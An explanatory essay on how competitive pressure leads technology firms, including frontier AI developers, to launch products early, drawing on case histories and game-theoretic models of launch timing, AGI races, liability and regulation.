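# Competitive pressure to launch early in technology firms: past cases and what they show about AI developers

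## How to tell that a rival rushed a launch

Competitive deployment pressure is the incentive to release a product sooner because a rival has released a competing one or seems about to. Critics have blamed it for faulty launches in search, social media, consumer hardware, aircraft and self-driving cars. They now blame it for decisions by frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over the next five years. "Competitive dynamics", a race between developers or states that makes unsafe releases more likely, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 on a five-point scale.

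Ratings like these record what experts expect of a whole industry, so they can't establish whether a particular launch was rushed. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that competition may affect how thoroughly a developer evaluates a system, how wide a safety margin it keeps and when it launches, but that anyone who claims such an effect must show that it occurred in the setting in question.

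A firm rushes a launch when, to meet a date, it shortens, skips or overrules testing, review or repairs that it had planned or normally does. This often affects pre-release testing, in which the firm or outsiders check a product for faults and dangers. A firm can rush a launch without pressure from a rival, so the rush and its cause each need their own evidence.

### Other reasons for haste

In 1982 the games company Atari gave the programmer Howard Scott Warshaw five weeks to write a game of the film *E.T. the Extra-Terrestrial*. Warshaw's explanation, which appears in Guinness World Records' *Shortest development period for a videogame film conversion*, is that talks over the film licence left only five weeks to catch the Christmas market, when no one had ever finished a game in less than five or six months. Here a contract and a holiday account for the hurry. (Rival games also compete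 for Christmas money, so a seasonal deadline may have some rivalry in it, but that is a long way from answering a particular competitor's launch.)

HealthCare.gov, the US government's website for buying health insurance, had no commercial rival. It broke down as soon as it opened on October 1, 2013. The health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), found that the agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), never completed end-to-end testing, the last check of whether all the parts work together, because the parts arrived too late. The law behind the site required insurance cover to begin by January 1, 2014, but it did not fix the launch date, as some staff thought. Other staff feared that a delay would help opponents in Congress repeal the law, and the main contractor never asked for more time because the White House had publicly committed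 itself to October 1.

Even an unofficial deadline can lead to rushed decisions. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea grant 18.64% of their drug approvals in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also surge at month-ends and before national holidays. No formal quota explains the pattern, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to officials trying to finish pending work. Drugs approved just before these dates later had significantly more reported adverse effects, including deaths.

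A firm may rush a launch for reasons other than competition. A listed company may have promised its shareholders a product by the end of a quarter, or an ambitious manager may want a launch to show for the year. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a mathematical model of AI development, divides the pressure to move fast into impatience for the gains, disregard for the danger to others, and competition with rivals.

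### What a firm fears from coming second

First-mover advantage is the lasting gain in customers, data or profit that comes from releasing before rivals. The first café in a new railway station, for example, can take the spot beside the ticket barrier and become part of commuters' routine. The standard treatment is *First Movers Advantages*, a 1988 review by the business scholars David Montgomery and Marvin Lieberman. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* recounts the three mechanisms they named, which are a lead in technology, a hold on scarce resources such as good sites or distribution channels, and customer loyalty. The 1988 review also lists advantages for latecomers, who can free-ride on the pioneer's spending and wait until the market and the technology are less uncertain. Nearly four decades later, Lieberman thinks being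 first is better in some circumstances, a much weaker claim than the advice business schools once gave.

The fear of coming second makes most sense where there are network effects, meaning that a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A telephone, for example, becomes more useful to its owner with every friend who gets one. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, explains that early buyers influence later ones, so a network that looks likely to succeed tends to succeed for that reason. Firms therefore compete hard for the first customers with low prices and early announcements. Switching costs, the expense and trouble of changing supplier, have a similar effect. Someone who moves to a new bank, for instance, has to close one account, open another and redirect every regular payment. Once customers face such costs, a firm can earn from them for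 years, so it competes fiercely to sign them up before its rivals do.

A firm may accept a dangerous launch partly because of external harm, which is damage that falls on other people and that the firm does not pay for. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) uses the textbook example of a factory whose smoke spoils life for the family next door at no cost to the factory. A firm that weighs only its own gains and losses will take more of this kind of risk than the public would choose. If its rivals do the same, they may enter a race to the bottom, in which each firm takes less care because the others do, and all end up worse off than if none had done so.

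Managers act on what they believe about rivals, which may be wrong. The best evidence comes from science. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied laboratories that compete to work out the shapes of proteins, a field with objective measures of quality. According to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped—and It's Hurting Science* (2025), teams on the most competitive proteins finished two months faster than teams on less sought-after ones, and their work was significantly worse. The researchers also surveyed 877 structural biologists, who put their chance of losing a race at 27%, when it was actually 3%. They expected a beaten project to get 59% fewer citations, but it got only 21% fewer. A company could likewise rush a launch to beat a competitor that is far from ready.

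### Four questions to ask of a case

1. Did a rival's move precede the decision?
2. Did the firm shorten, skip or overrule a planned check?
3. Did the resulting fault come from what the firm skipped?
4. Would the firm have acted otherwise without the rival?

They apply as well to Google's chatbot Bard as to Boeing's 737 MAX airliner.

The relevant date in the order of events is when the firm decided to launch, which may be months before the public launch. A rival's expected move also counts, but only with evidence that managers expected it.

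Outsiders seldom know which checks a firm had planned before a launch, so they usually cannot tell whether it dropped one. AI developers are a partial exception because several publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. Anyone can compare a launch with these rules.

A skipped check may be unrelated to the fault that followed. A firm that skips a security review and then has slow servers has been careless, but the review would not have prevented the slowness. The link is stronger in the case of HealthCare.gov. After the launch, CMS discovered that the software sometimes queried its database more than 100 times for an operation that should need one or two requests. Thorough testing would probably have exposed this. It is less clear that testing would have prevented the breakdown, because CMS would also have needed time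 to make repairs, and nobody in its leadership seriously discussed moving the launch date.

The hardest thing to establish is what the firm would have done without the rival. Nobody can rerun the launch, so researchers rely on comparisons. Hill and Stein found that the link between competition and hasty, poorer work was weaker among scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first, as one would expect if competition caused the haste.

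Laboratory games offer another kind of evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired players who chose between a safe and an unsafe move in each round. The safe move took a player one step forward. The unsafe move took them a step and a half forward and had a higher immediate payoff, but it carried a growing risk of a setback. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and those who had fallen behind chose it more than those ahead. I would not rely heavily on this result.

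The pattern came from exploratory analysis after the preregistered hypotheses had failed. Every player also had an opponent, so the experiment cannot show how people behave without one.

A single company has no control group, so the closest available comparisons are with its plans from before the rival moved and with how it handled earlier launches. For instance, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) had once delayed its Medicare drug benefit website by three weeks because the site was not working, so delaying HealthCare.gov in 2013 would have had a precedent.

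### Which evidence counts for most

Internal documents obtained by courts or investigators are the first evidence to check. People wrote them before they knew how the launch would turn out, and usually without an outside reader in mind. The documents can show who knew of a fault, who dropped a test and what reason they gave. One CMS technician, for example, emailed that the project was "in bad shape". But an email gives one person's opinion, and the parties to a lawsuit pick the documents that help them. Some decisions are also never written down. CMS leaders never formally discussed a delay, so there is no memo rejecting one.

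Official inquiries rank just below, because their findings add an investigator's judgement to the raw record. They draw on many sources, but they establish motives and states of mind less easily than events. The HHS Office of Inspector General interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors and reviewed thousands of documents. That was enough to reconstruct the sequence of events and the state of testing, but the office still could not say why senior leaders had failed to grasp how badly the project was going.

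Named witnesses can describe what they saw, and others can challenge them, but witnesses also have interests to protect. The video game *Cyberpunk 2077* came out in December 2020, after three delays, in poor condition on older consoles. GamesIndustry.biz's *Cyberpunk 2077 developers were updating the last gen version* quotes an admission by its maker, CD Projekt, that the board had been "too focused on releasing the game". A board member denied that there had been any internal or external pressure to launch on that date. The admission is more credible than the denial because it hurt the people who made it, but it does not explain why the board was so focused on release. Witnesses are even less reliable about what would have happened in other circumstances. In Engadget's *The true story of the worst video game in history* (2014), Warshaw, who wrote *E.T.*, doubts that Atari would have released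 the game under its founder, Nolan Bushnell, who released games only once they were fun. This is an informed guess made three decades later.

The public often first learns of a dispute inside a firm from anonymous staff. In *Sony pulls Cyberpunk 2077 video game from PlayStation store after user complaints*, Schreier (2020) relied on two unnamed people to describe a meeting where angry CD Projekt employees questioned the board. Two people can be enough to show that a meeting took place and what its mood was, but readers cannot judge how much unnamed sources knew about the board's reasons or whether they held grudges.

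Launch dates alone are the weakest evidence that a rival rushed a launch. They can rule a rival out if the firm set its date before it knew of or suspected the competing product, but they can't prove that the rival was responsible, because two firms may launch in the same month due to the same trade fair or new chip. Cohen and colleagues had data on thousands of approvals, so they could check other explanations, such as harder cases piling up in December. A single pair of launch dates is too little data for such checks.

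Even good evidence about one case may mislead readers about the rest because of a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the known cases were picked for their outcome. Disasters lead to inquiries and lawsuits, but hardly anyone investigates when a company skips a test and the launch goes well.

### Why speed alone is no fault

A firm can release a product quickly and still test it well if it began early, put more people on testing or built something simple. Delay doesn't guarantee quality either, since *Cyberpunk 2077* was postponed three times and still launched with serious bugs. Delay also harms users who have to go without the product. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed drug reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they don't conclude that the rush does harm on balance, because they could not observe how many patients benefited from the drugs. If regulators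 are too cautious in general, faster reviews might do more good than harm.

Iterative deployment means releasing a product in steps and correcting faults as use reveals them. A firm that does this as planned has not skipped anything. One CMS official described the HealthCare.gov launch as a test of the system, with repairs to follow, and CMS did get the site working for heavy use within two months. But CMS had opened the site to the whole country on the first day instead of in steps, so it could not find the faults with a small group of users first.

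People who agree on all of this still disagree about what usually determines the outcome. Some think rivalry causes the haste, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that rivalry may push AI developers into a race to the bottom even if they don't intend one. Others think markets and law correct the haste, because customers abandon bad products and courts and regulators make firms pay for the damage. Still others think management decides the outcome, since firms under the same pressure can choose differently and an agency with no competitor launched a website that did not work.

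## The view that rivalry makes firms launch too early

People who blame rivalry for hasty launches argue that a firm loses customers while it tests, so even a careful manager who would like to wait decides to launch early. On this view, replacing the managers would change little, but it would help to reduce how much any of the rivals can gain by launching first.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, applies the argument to AI. They write that companies often race to offer the first product rather than the safest. A developer with rigorous safety procedures is slower, so less scrupulous competitors can take its customers unless it relaxes those procedures. Either way, the market gets products made with less care.

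The claim that rivalry makes firms launch too early is different from the claim that greed does. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists race dynamics separately from corporate indifference. Race dynamics create pressure to release systems before adequate safety testing, while corporate indifference leads companies to accept known risks when profits are at stake. An indifferent company would take those risks even if it had no competitors.

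### Disasters, addictive feeds and AI companies

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* takes some of its evidence from Microsoft, which added a chatbot to its search engine in February 2023. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that "a race starts today". Sam Schillace, another Microsoft executive, warned in an internal email that stopping to worry about "things that can be fixed later" would be an "absolutely fatal error". The email is better evidence than the speech because Schillace was not trying to impress the public. It shows that a senior executive thought delay was more dangerous than faults, but it does not show whether the company dropped any tests.

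Hendrycks and colleagues also cite older industrial disasters. In the 1960s Ford faced growing competition from imported cars and planned to design and build a new model, the Pinto, in only 25 months. The Pinto's fuel tank sat near the rear bumper and could explode in a rear-end collision, and people died in the fires. Boeing rushed out a more fuel-efficient airliner to compete with Airbus. It tested the new flight-control software inadequately and gave pilots too little training, and two crashes killed 346 people.

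Their other example, the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, fits the argument less well. The leak killed thousands of people after the company had neglected maintenance and staff training as profits fell. The neglect may well have been a result of competition, but the company wasn't rushing a launch. Even the Pinto is weaker evidence than it looks, because a short schedule and a badly placed tank don't establish that Ford would have moved the tank if it had taken another year.

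The more ambitious part of the argument is that natural selection also acts on many technologies. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection operates wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics and spread at different rates. Hendrycks and colleagues think many technologies meet these conditions. For example, a social media company keeps the formats that hold people's attention and drops the rest. A platform that refuses to use addictive formats loses influence to platforms that use them, so addictive design spreads even if nobody intends it to.

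Hendrycks and colleagues read the history of AI companies in the same way. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it adopted a "capped-profit" structure because it needed capital to keep up with better-funded rivals. Employees worried about safety left and founded Anthropic, which later decided it had to sell products too. They conclude that the staff's values "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures". The history does not support so strong a conclusion, because two companies that both need revenue can still differ in how long they test a product before selling it.

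The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit known for its criticism of social media, makes a similar comparison. Its founders, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, describe social media as humanity's first contact with AI, through algorithms that choose what people see. Social media companies competed for users' attention, and one that held back would have lost it to the others. Harris and Raskin expect AI companies to repeat the pattern as they compete to reach as many people as possible with their chatbots.

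The comparison supports a race to the bottom better than it supports a rushed launch. An addictive feed works as its designers intended, and another six months of testing might have made it more addictive. We need a different argument to explain why firms release products with faults they would rather not have.

### Why software firms sell first and repair later

The security engineer Ross Anderson gave an economic explanation for launching before a product is secure in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). Software costs a great deal to write and almost nothing to copy, and it has network effects and high switching costs. One product therefore often ends up with most of the market, so a few months' lead can be worth a lot. Security also makes it harder for outside programmers to write the applications that make a new system worth buying. A vendor that wants to win therefore makes its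 system easy to write for, and adds security once its customers can't easily leave. Anderson regarded this as a rational response to the market rather than incompetence.

Arora, Caulkins and Telang added the cost of repair to this argument in *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006). A carmaker with a faulty brake has to pay a mechanic to work on every car, but a software company can write one patch and send it to every customer for almost nothing. A patch that costs $1 million to write, for instance, works out at $1,000 per customer for a firm with a thousand customers and $1 for a firm with a million. The bigger the market, the more a firm earns by selling early and the more willing it is to repair the product afterwards.

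A monopolist may also release a product early, with many bugs, if they are cheap to fix later, so such a release is not proof of rivalry. Early release isn't always bad for customers, since they get to use the product sooner. Rivalry adds the danger that competitors will take the market before a late seller launches.

The argument also depends on repairs arriving in time. A patch can stop a program from crashing, but it can't undo the theft of a customer's bank details. The important question about Schillace's "things that can be fixed later" was which faults belonged in that category.

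### A launch game for two firms

The physicist Max Tegmark said in 2023 that the world was "witnessing a race to the bottom that must be stopped". Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) quote this warning in *AI Safety and Competition* and ask when competition would have this effect. Their mathematical model has two firms and two periods. Each firm has an AI product that may be unsafe and decides whether to launch it immediately or wait. A firm that launches learns whether its product is safe. If it isn't, the firm withdraws it and pays for some of the harm. A firm that waits can test its product first, but a firm that launches alone has a first-mover advantage because it keeps more than half of the market later.

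A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the logic. Two firms have products so alike that both are safe or neither is, and there is a 10% chance that they are unsafe. Testing takes one period and always reveals whether they are safe. Safe products bring in 10 in total during the first period and 100 later. A firm that launches an unsafe product loses 100. If only one firm launches early, it takes 70% of later sales. Otherwise, the firms split all sales equally.

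If both wait, each has a 90% chance of earning half of the later sales, so its expected payoff is 0.9 × 50 = 45. Neither risks the loss of 100, because testing would reveal the danger.

If one firm launches alone, it has a 90% chance of earning 10 now and 70 later, and a 10% chance of losing 100. Its expected payoff is 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 100 = 62. The firm that waited gets the remaining 30% of later sales if the product is safe, so its expected payoff is 0.9 × 30 = 27.

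If both firms launch, each has a 90% chance of earning 55 (5 now and 50 later) and a 10% chance of losing 100, so the expected payoff for each is 0.9 × 55 − 0.1 × 100 = 39.5.

| | The rival waits | The rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm waits** | 45 each | Firm 27, rival 62 |
| **The firm launches** | Firm 62, rival 27 | 39.5 each |

Each firm does better by launching, whatever its rival does. It gets 62 instead of 45 if the rival waits, and 39.5 instead of 27 if the rival launches. So both launch and get 39.5 each, although each would have got 45 if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The public may lose more than the firms do, because there is a 10% chance that both firms release an unsafe product that testing would have caught.

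The firms are tempted to launch early by the 70% share of later sales that comes with being first. Early sales are worth only 10 in total, and a firm that cared only about them would expect to lose 1 by launching alone. If the first firm's share of later sales falls below about 51%, a firm no longer gains by launching ahead of a waiting rival, so both wait. Between about 51% and 56%, one firm launches and the other prefers to wait and accept the smaller share. Both launch only if the share is above about 56%. How often being first brings such a large and lasting gain is an empirical question, and the answer differs between industries.

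In this example, a higher chance that the product is unsafe also weakens the incentive to launch early. With the later share at 70%, launching is no longer the best reply to a rival's launch once that chance exceeds 20%. Above about 23%, launching is no longer the best reply to a waiting rival either.

### How fear of a rival can be enough

In the model of Choi and colleagues, unlike in the example, two firms that both launch an unsafe product each have half of the customers and so each pay half of the liability. If the example split the loss this way, two firms that launched together would expect 44.5 each, only slightly less than the 45 they would get by waiting. Launching would also remain the best reply to a rival's launch until the danger reached 33%.

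When the danger is between 23% and 33%, both firms waiting and both firms launching are stable outcomes, because each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do. At a danger of 25%, the firms expect 37.5 each if both wait and 28.75 each if both launch. Choi and colleagues call the worse outcome a race to the bottom driven by FOMO, the "fear of missing out".

This result means that managers' beliefs about a rival matter, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where a firm launches regardless of what it expects its rival to do. Such beliefs can be badly mistaken, as Hill and Stein's survey of structural biologists suggests: respondents put their chance of losing a race at nine times its true level. Two companies could rush their products out because each has heard a false rumour about the other.

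### When firms hold back too long

In practice, tests miss faults and rival products are never identical. When Choi and colleagues allow for both, they find that firms can launch too late as well as too early.

They begin with a single firm whose product has a chance λ (lambda) of being unsafe. The firm's liability, L, is measured in multiples of the profit from one period of safe sales. If there is only one period, a launch is worth (1 − λ) − λL. This is positive only if λ is below 1/(1 + L), so a firm with a liability of nine times that profit would launch only if the chance of the product being unsafe was below 10%.

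A second period makes the firm more willing to launch, because a launch reveals whether the product is safe and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. Testing gives weaker information because, in the model, a test never flags a safe product but catches only some unsafe ones. If a product has a 10% chance of being unsafe and a test catches half of all unsafe products, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 5%. If the firm cares equally about both periods, a test that catches fewer than half of unsafe products makes no difference to its decision.

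The single firm may launch earlier or later than would be best for society, because it ignores harm that it doesn't pay for but also ignores what consumers gain. Choi and colleagues calculate that its timing is right when its liability equals the total harm divided by one plus the ratio of consumers' gains to profit. For example, if consumers gain twice as much as the firm and the harm is 300, the right liability is 100. With a lower liability, the firm would launch too readily even without a rival.

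To separate rivalry from this effect, they compare two competing firms with the same two firms choosing their launch dates together to earn the highest joint profit. Within the model, this shows what the firms would have done without the rivalry, which is hard to establish for a real company.

Suppose first that testing is perfect. Firms then learn nothing from an early launch that they couldn't learn from a test, so firms deciding together would wait if they expected the launch to lose money in the first period. A competing firm weighs that expected loss against the value of a lead over its rival. Both firms launch if the lead is worth more than the loss, and both wait if it is worth less than half the loss. If the value is between those two amounts, a firm launches only if it expects its rival to launch too, because the two would then share the loss.

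Similar products make the race to launch worse. A lead matters only if the rival also has a safe product to sell later, since otherwise the firm has the market to itself. Products built in the same way are more likely to turn out safe together, so a lead is more likely to matter. Choi and colleagues think this applies to AI, where many products rest on a small number of underlying models.

When tests are poor, however, a firm whose product is similar to its rival's has a reason to wait. If the rival launches first, the firm learns whether its own product is safe without bearing the risk. Two firms deciding together would launch, because what they would learn is worth the risk to them jointly. Competing firms may each wait for the other, so that only one launches or neither does. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. It can happen even with unrelated products if being first brings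 little advantage, because a firm may wait in the hope that its rival will fail and leave it the whole market.

Whether firms launch too early or wait too long depends largely on the level of danger. For their general case, Choi and colleagues set a firm's liability equal to one period's profit and give both periods equal weight. As the danger rises from 50%, firms in the model switch from launching too early to waiting too long. If an early launcher keeps 70% of later sales, the switch happens at about 58%. Above about 73%, no firm launches early, whether the firms compete or cooperate, so competition does no damage. A larger first-mover advantage extends the range in which firms race, but only up to a danger of two-thirds.

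These percentages are high because the liability is very low. No regulator would tolerate a car or a drug that was more likely than not to cause a catastrophe. The order of the outcomes is more useful than the percentages, and it suggests that firms are most likely to launch too early when the danger is moderate, being first is very profitable and they sell similar products.

The model's simplifying assumptions may make early launches look better than they are in reality. A firm can withdraw an unsafe product and prevent all further harm, and it always stays in business to pay what it owes. The two firms also start out identical, and neither can spend more to make its product safer. Choi and colleagues propose studying such safety spending next.

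### Whether more rivals mean more haste

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. The model centres on how each firm divides its limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on safety makes a catastrophe less likely, but it slows the firm down and so lowers its chance of winning.

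If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. This happens because a firm that slows down is the only one to lose some chance of winning, while everyone shares the benefit of a safer race.

In the model, the expected value of reaching AGI also turns from positive to negative once the number of firms passes a critical level, because the danger to a firm then outweighs the benefit. The firms race anyway. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

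An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose a firm values winning at 100 and a catastrophe at −100. Three rivals are already racing, which creates a 58% chance of catastrophe, and a fourth firm would raise it to 60%. If the firm stays out, its expected payoff is −58. If it joins, it has a one-in-four chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 0.4 × 25 − 60 = −50. It therefore joins, even though its expected payoff would be only 0.4 × 100 − 60 = −20 if it were certain to win whenever catastrophe was avoided.

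This result depends on the assumptions that the catastrophe hurts bystanders as much as competitors and that the other firms carry on if this one stays out. The first assumption rarely holds for ordinary products. When a rival's car catches fire, a carmaker that stayed out of that market loses nothing and may gain customers. This part of the theory therefore explains little about the launch of a phone or a search engine.

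According to UChicago Harris, the model helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster and ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. Rules that bind everyone would free each company from the pressure to match its rivals. There are other possible explanations for their behaviour. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, mention critics who warn that government intervention might mainly protect established firms and their profits.

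An earlier model by one of the same economists leads to a different conclusion about how the number of developers affects safety. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) found that a single developer is the most careful, two rivals can be the most reckless, and adding more rivals then makes the contest safer. Developers in this model choose how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, and the loosest restrictions any developer chooses determine the danger to everyone.

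The difference arises because a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide the winner when there are many competitors. With N equal competitors, the gain from extra recklessness is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two firms, 0.19 for four and 0.09 for ten. But in the 2026 model, adding firms splits a fixed pool of resources more ways, and each firm devotes a larger share of its portion to speed. Neither model is based on data about how real firms behave when a competitor enters. People who think rivalry is dangerous can therefore agree that one firm would be safer than two but disagree about whether ten are worse than three.

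Polborn's model supports, in theory, the claim that a race makes careful firms reckless too. In the model, a developer with tighter restrictions than its most reckless rival lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, because the rival has already set the level of danger. All the firms therefore end up equally reckless, and how reckless they are depends only on the preferences of the firm that cares most about winning. The result holds only if one firm can endanger everyone. If each firm's restrictions protected its own customers, careful firms would have a reason to keep them.

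*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* goes further and estimates how much of the danger comes from rivalry. The economist Li Gan models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Three competing developers get through it in 18 months, while a common rule for all three would stretch it to 69. In the main scenario, where development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, removing the contest explains 65% of the extra danger from racing. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, it explains 44%. (Both figures are averages, because the answer depends on whether one removes the contest or the firms' disregard for others first.)

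These percentages depend partly on the method. Gan assumes that competing developers put half of their computing power into research, calculates how much of that share can be explained by impatience and disregard for others, and attributes the rest to rivalry. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of rivalry fits the assumed pace. A developer whose managers think the danger is small may simply see little reason to slow down.

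### Whether danger or a promise slows a race

Economists' models differ on whether firms race less as the stakes rise. In *AI Safety and Competition*, greater danger eventually stops early launches. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. It describes a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. A higher risk of catastrophe enlarges this region, because a firm that holds back expects to suffer the catastrophe anyway and has no chance of winning the prize.

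Fudenberg and Koh find that danger can make firms cooperate. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, while safety research advances at a steady pace. The further the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, the greater the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If this risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, racing forever is no longer stable, and the leader pauses to let safety research catch up. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible.

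The disagreement depends on whether a firm makes itself safer by holding back. The leader Fudenberg and Koh describe does, because its own lead creates the danger, but a firm in the "suicide region" doesn't, because its rival will continue regardless. With most faulty products, holding back clearly protects the firm, as when a company avoids a recall by delaying a defective phone. The question is harder when any of several competitors could cause a disaster.

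Restraint also depends on whether rivals can see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh find that if developers can hide their progress for a while before releasing a product, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This makes cheating on a shared slowdown more attractive and the slowdown harder to sustain.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about what one firm can do alone. If a company credibly commits to spending more on safety and moving more cautiously, its competitors slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Gan finds a weaker effect. When one developer slows to the pace that would be best for the group, its rivals slow only part of the way, so a pledge to slow down achieves little unless it binds everyone.

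The two-firm example suggests when such a promise would work. With a 10% danger, a firm that binds itself to wait gets only 27, because its rival still gains by launching alone. But with a 25% danger and a shared loss, each firm launches only because it expects the other to, so a believable promise to wait leads the rival to wait too. Each firm's expected payoff then rises from 28.75 to 37.5.

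## The views that markets, law or management matter more

In the two-firm example, a firm that launches an unsafe product loses 100, and both firms launch early. If the loss were more than 270, each firm would do better to wait whatever its rival did, even though the first to launch would still get 70% of later sales. People who trust markets and law think customers, courts and regulators often make failure expensive enough to persuade firms to wait. Those who stress management doubt that potential losses affect firms' decisions much, because companies with the same rivals and the same laws still treat safety differently.

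### An old problem with known remedies

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard the race to the bottom as an old problem that many industries have had. They argue that AI arms races may happen but will be specific to particular sectors, so each sector needs its own rules. For example, a company that sells AI for reading X-rays competes with other makers of medical software and answers to medical regulators, regardless of how chatbot companies compete. Their own examples include self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo outlasted the programmes of Uber and Cruise.

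Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to act, and they expect regulators to end a race by making firms pay for the harm they do. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* quotes a different view from Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, who says that industries can "self-regulate".

Their optimism depends on AI's effects arriving slowly. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, meaning that it can transform society, but not overnight. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan said that many bottlenecks stand between a more capable model and its effects on the economy, so the effects will take decades. If a hospital needs five years to build a new model into its work, then the hospital, its insurer and its regulator have that long to find faults that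 a hurried developer missed.

More recently, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think human and organisational change will set the pace. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on developers alone to prevent harm. They call for more resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, which they consider the most neglected defence. For example, a hospital that can go back to paper records for a day loses less when its AI system fails, however hurried the launch was.

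Even supporters of this view don't expect the correction to happen by itself, since resilience costs money that someone has to decide to spend. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay in the same series, warns policymakers that if they don't invest heavily in resilience, they will end up resorting to more onerous and less effective measures.

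The reply *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual early effects don't show that AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The Irish Times' *'I told you so' will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026) quotes this as one of his reasons for wanting to slow down.

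Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously, but in their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote. This may be the wrong test, because AI can speed up a developer's work by writing code and running experiments without producing a good paper. If Amodei is right, the next generation of models could arrive and replace the current one before a regulator finishes the rules for the current one.

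### What customers, courts and regulators need

Customers can punish a careless developer only if they can tell that it is careless and are able to switch. Anthropic argues that developers can nevertheless compete on safety, in what it calls a "race to the top". If one company wins customers, staff or goodwill with a good safety practice, the others have a reason to copy it. *The AI Safety Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that the most competitive AI company in the long run is the one the public trusts.

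Competition on safety works best for faults that hurt the buyer. A bank choosing an AI model cares whether the model leaks account details, because the bank would have to answer for the leak. It has much less reason to care whether the same model would help a stranger attack somebody else's computers. Competition can therefore make products more reliable without reducing harm to other people. *The AI Safety Paradox* also doubts that companies have kept to the plan of competing on safety. It argues that they lobby to weaken safety requirements, and that in several important cases the race to the top has become a race to the bottom.

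Liability can address harm to third parties that customers ignore. *A Well Traveled Path Forward for AI Products* compares AI developers with carmakers, which have a business reason to test their cars and make repairs promptly because they want to avoid injuries and costly claims. But to win a claim, an injured person may have to show that the company could have foreseen the harm and reasonably reduced the risk, and that its failure to do so contributed to the injury.

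Liability can fail to deter an early launch when victims can't prove all of the harm or the company can't pay for it. Suppose an unsafe product in the two-firm example did harm worth 300. Both firms would wait if they had to pay for all of it. If victims could prove only half of the harm, a firm would expect to pay 150, and both would launch early again. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so liability deters least where the possible harm is largest.

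Regulators can act before a product hurts anyone. *Who will put on the brakes first?* in the Financial Express points out that common rules also stop safety from being a competitive disadvantage. But regulators have to work at roughly the industry's pace, and they need people who can judge the product.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the expertise to evaluate frontier AI comes from building it, so most of it stays inside the companies. A regulator that borrows expertise from the firm may lose its independence. Boeing employees, for example, did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX that the Federal Aviation Administration nominally oversaw.

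### Repairing a product in public

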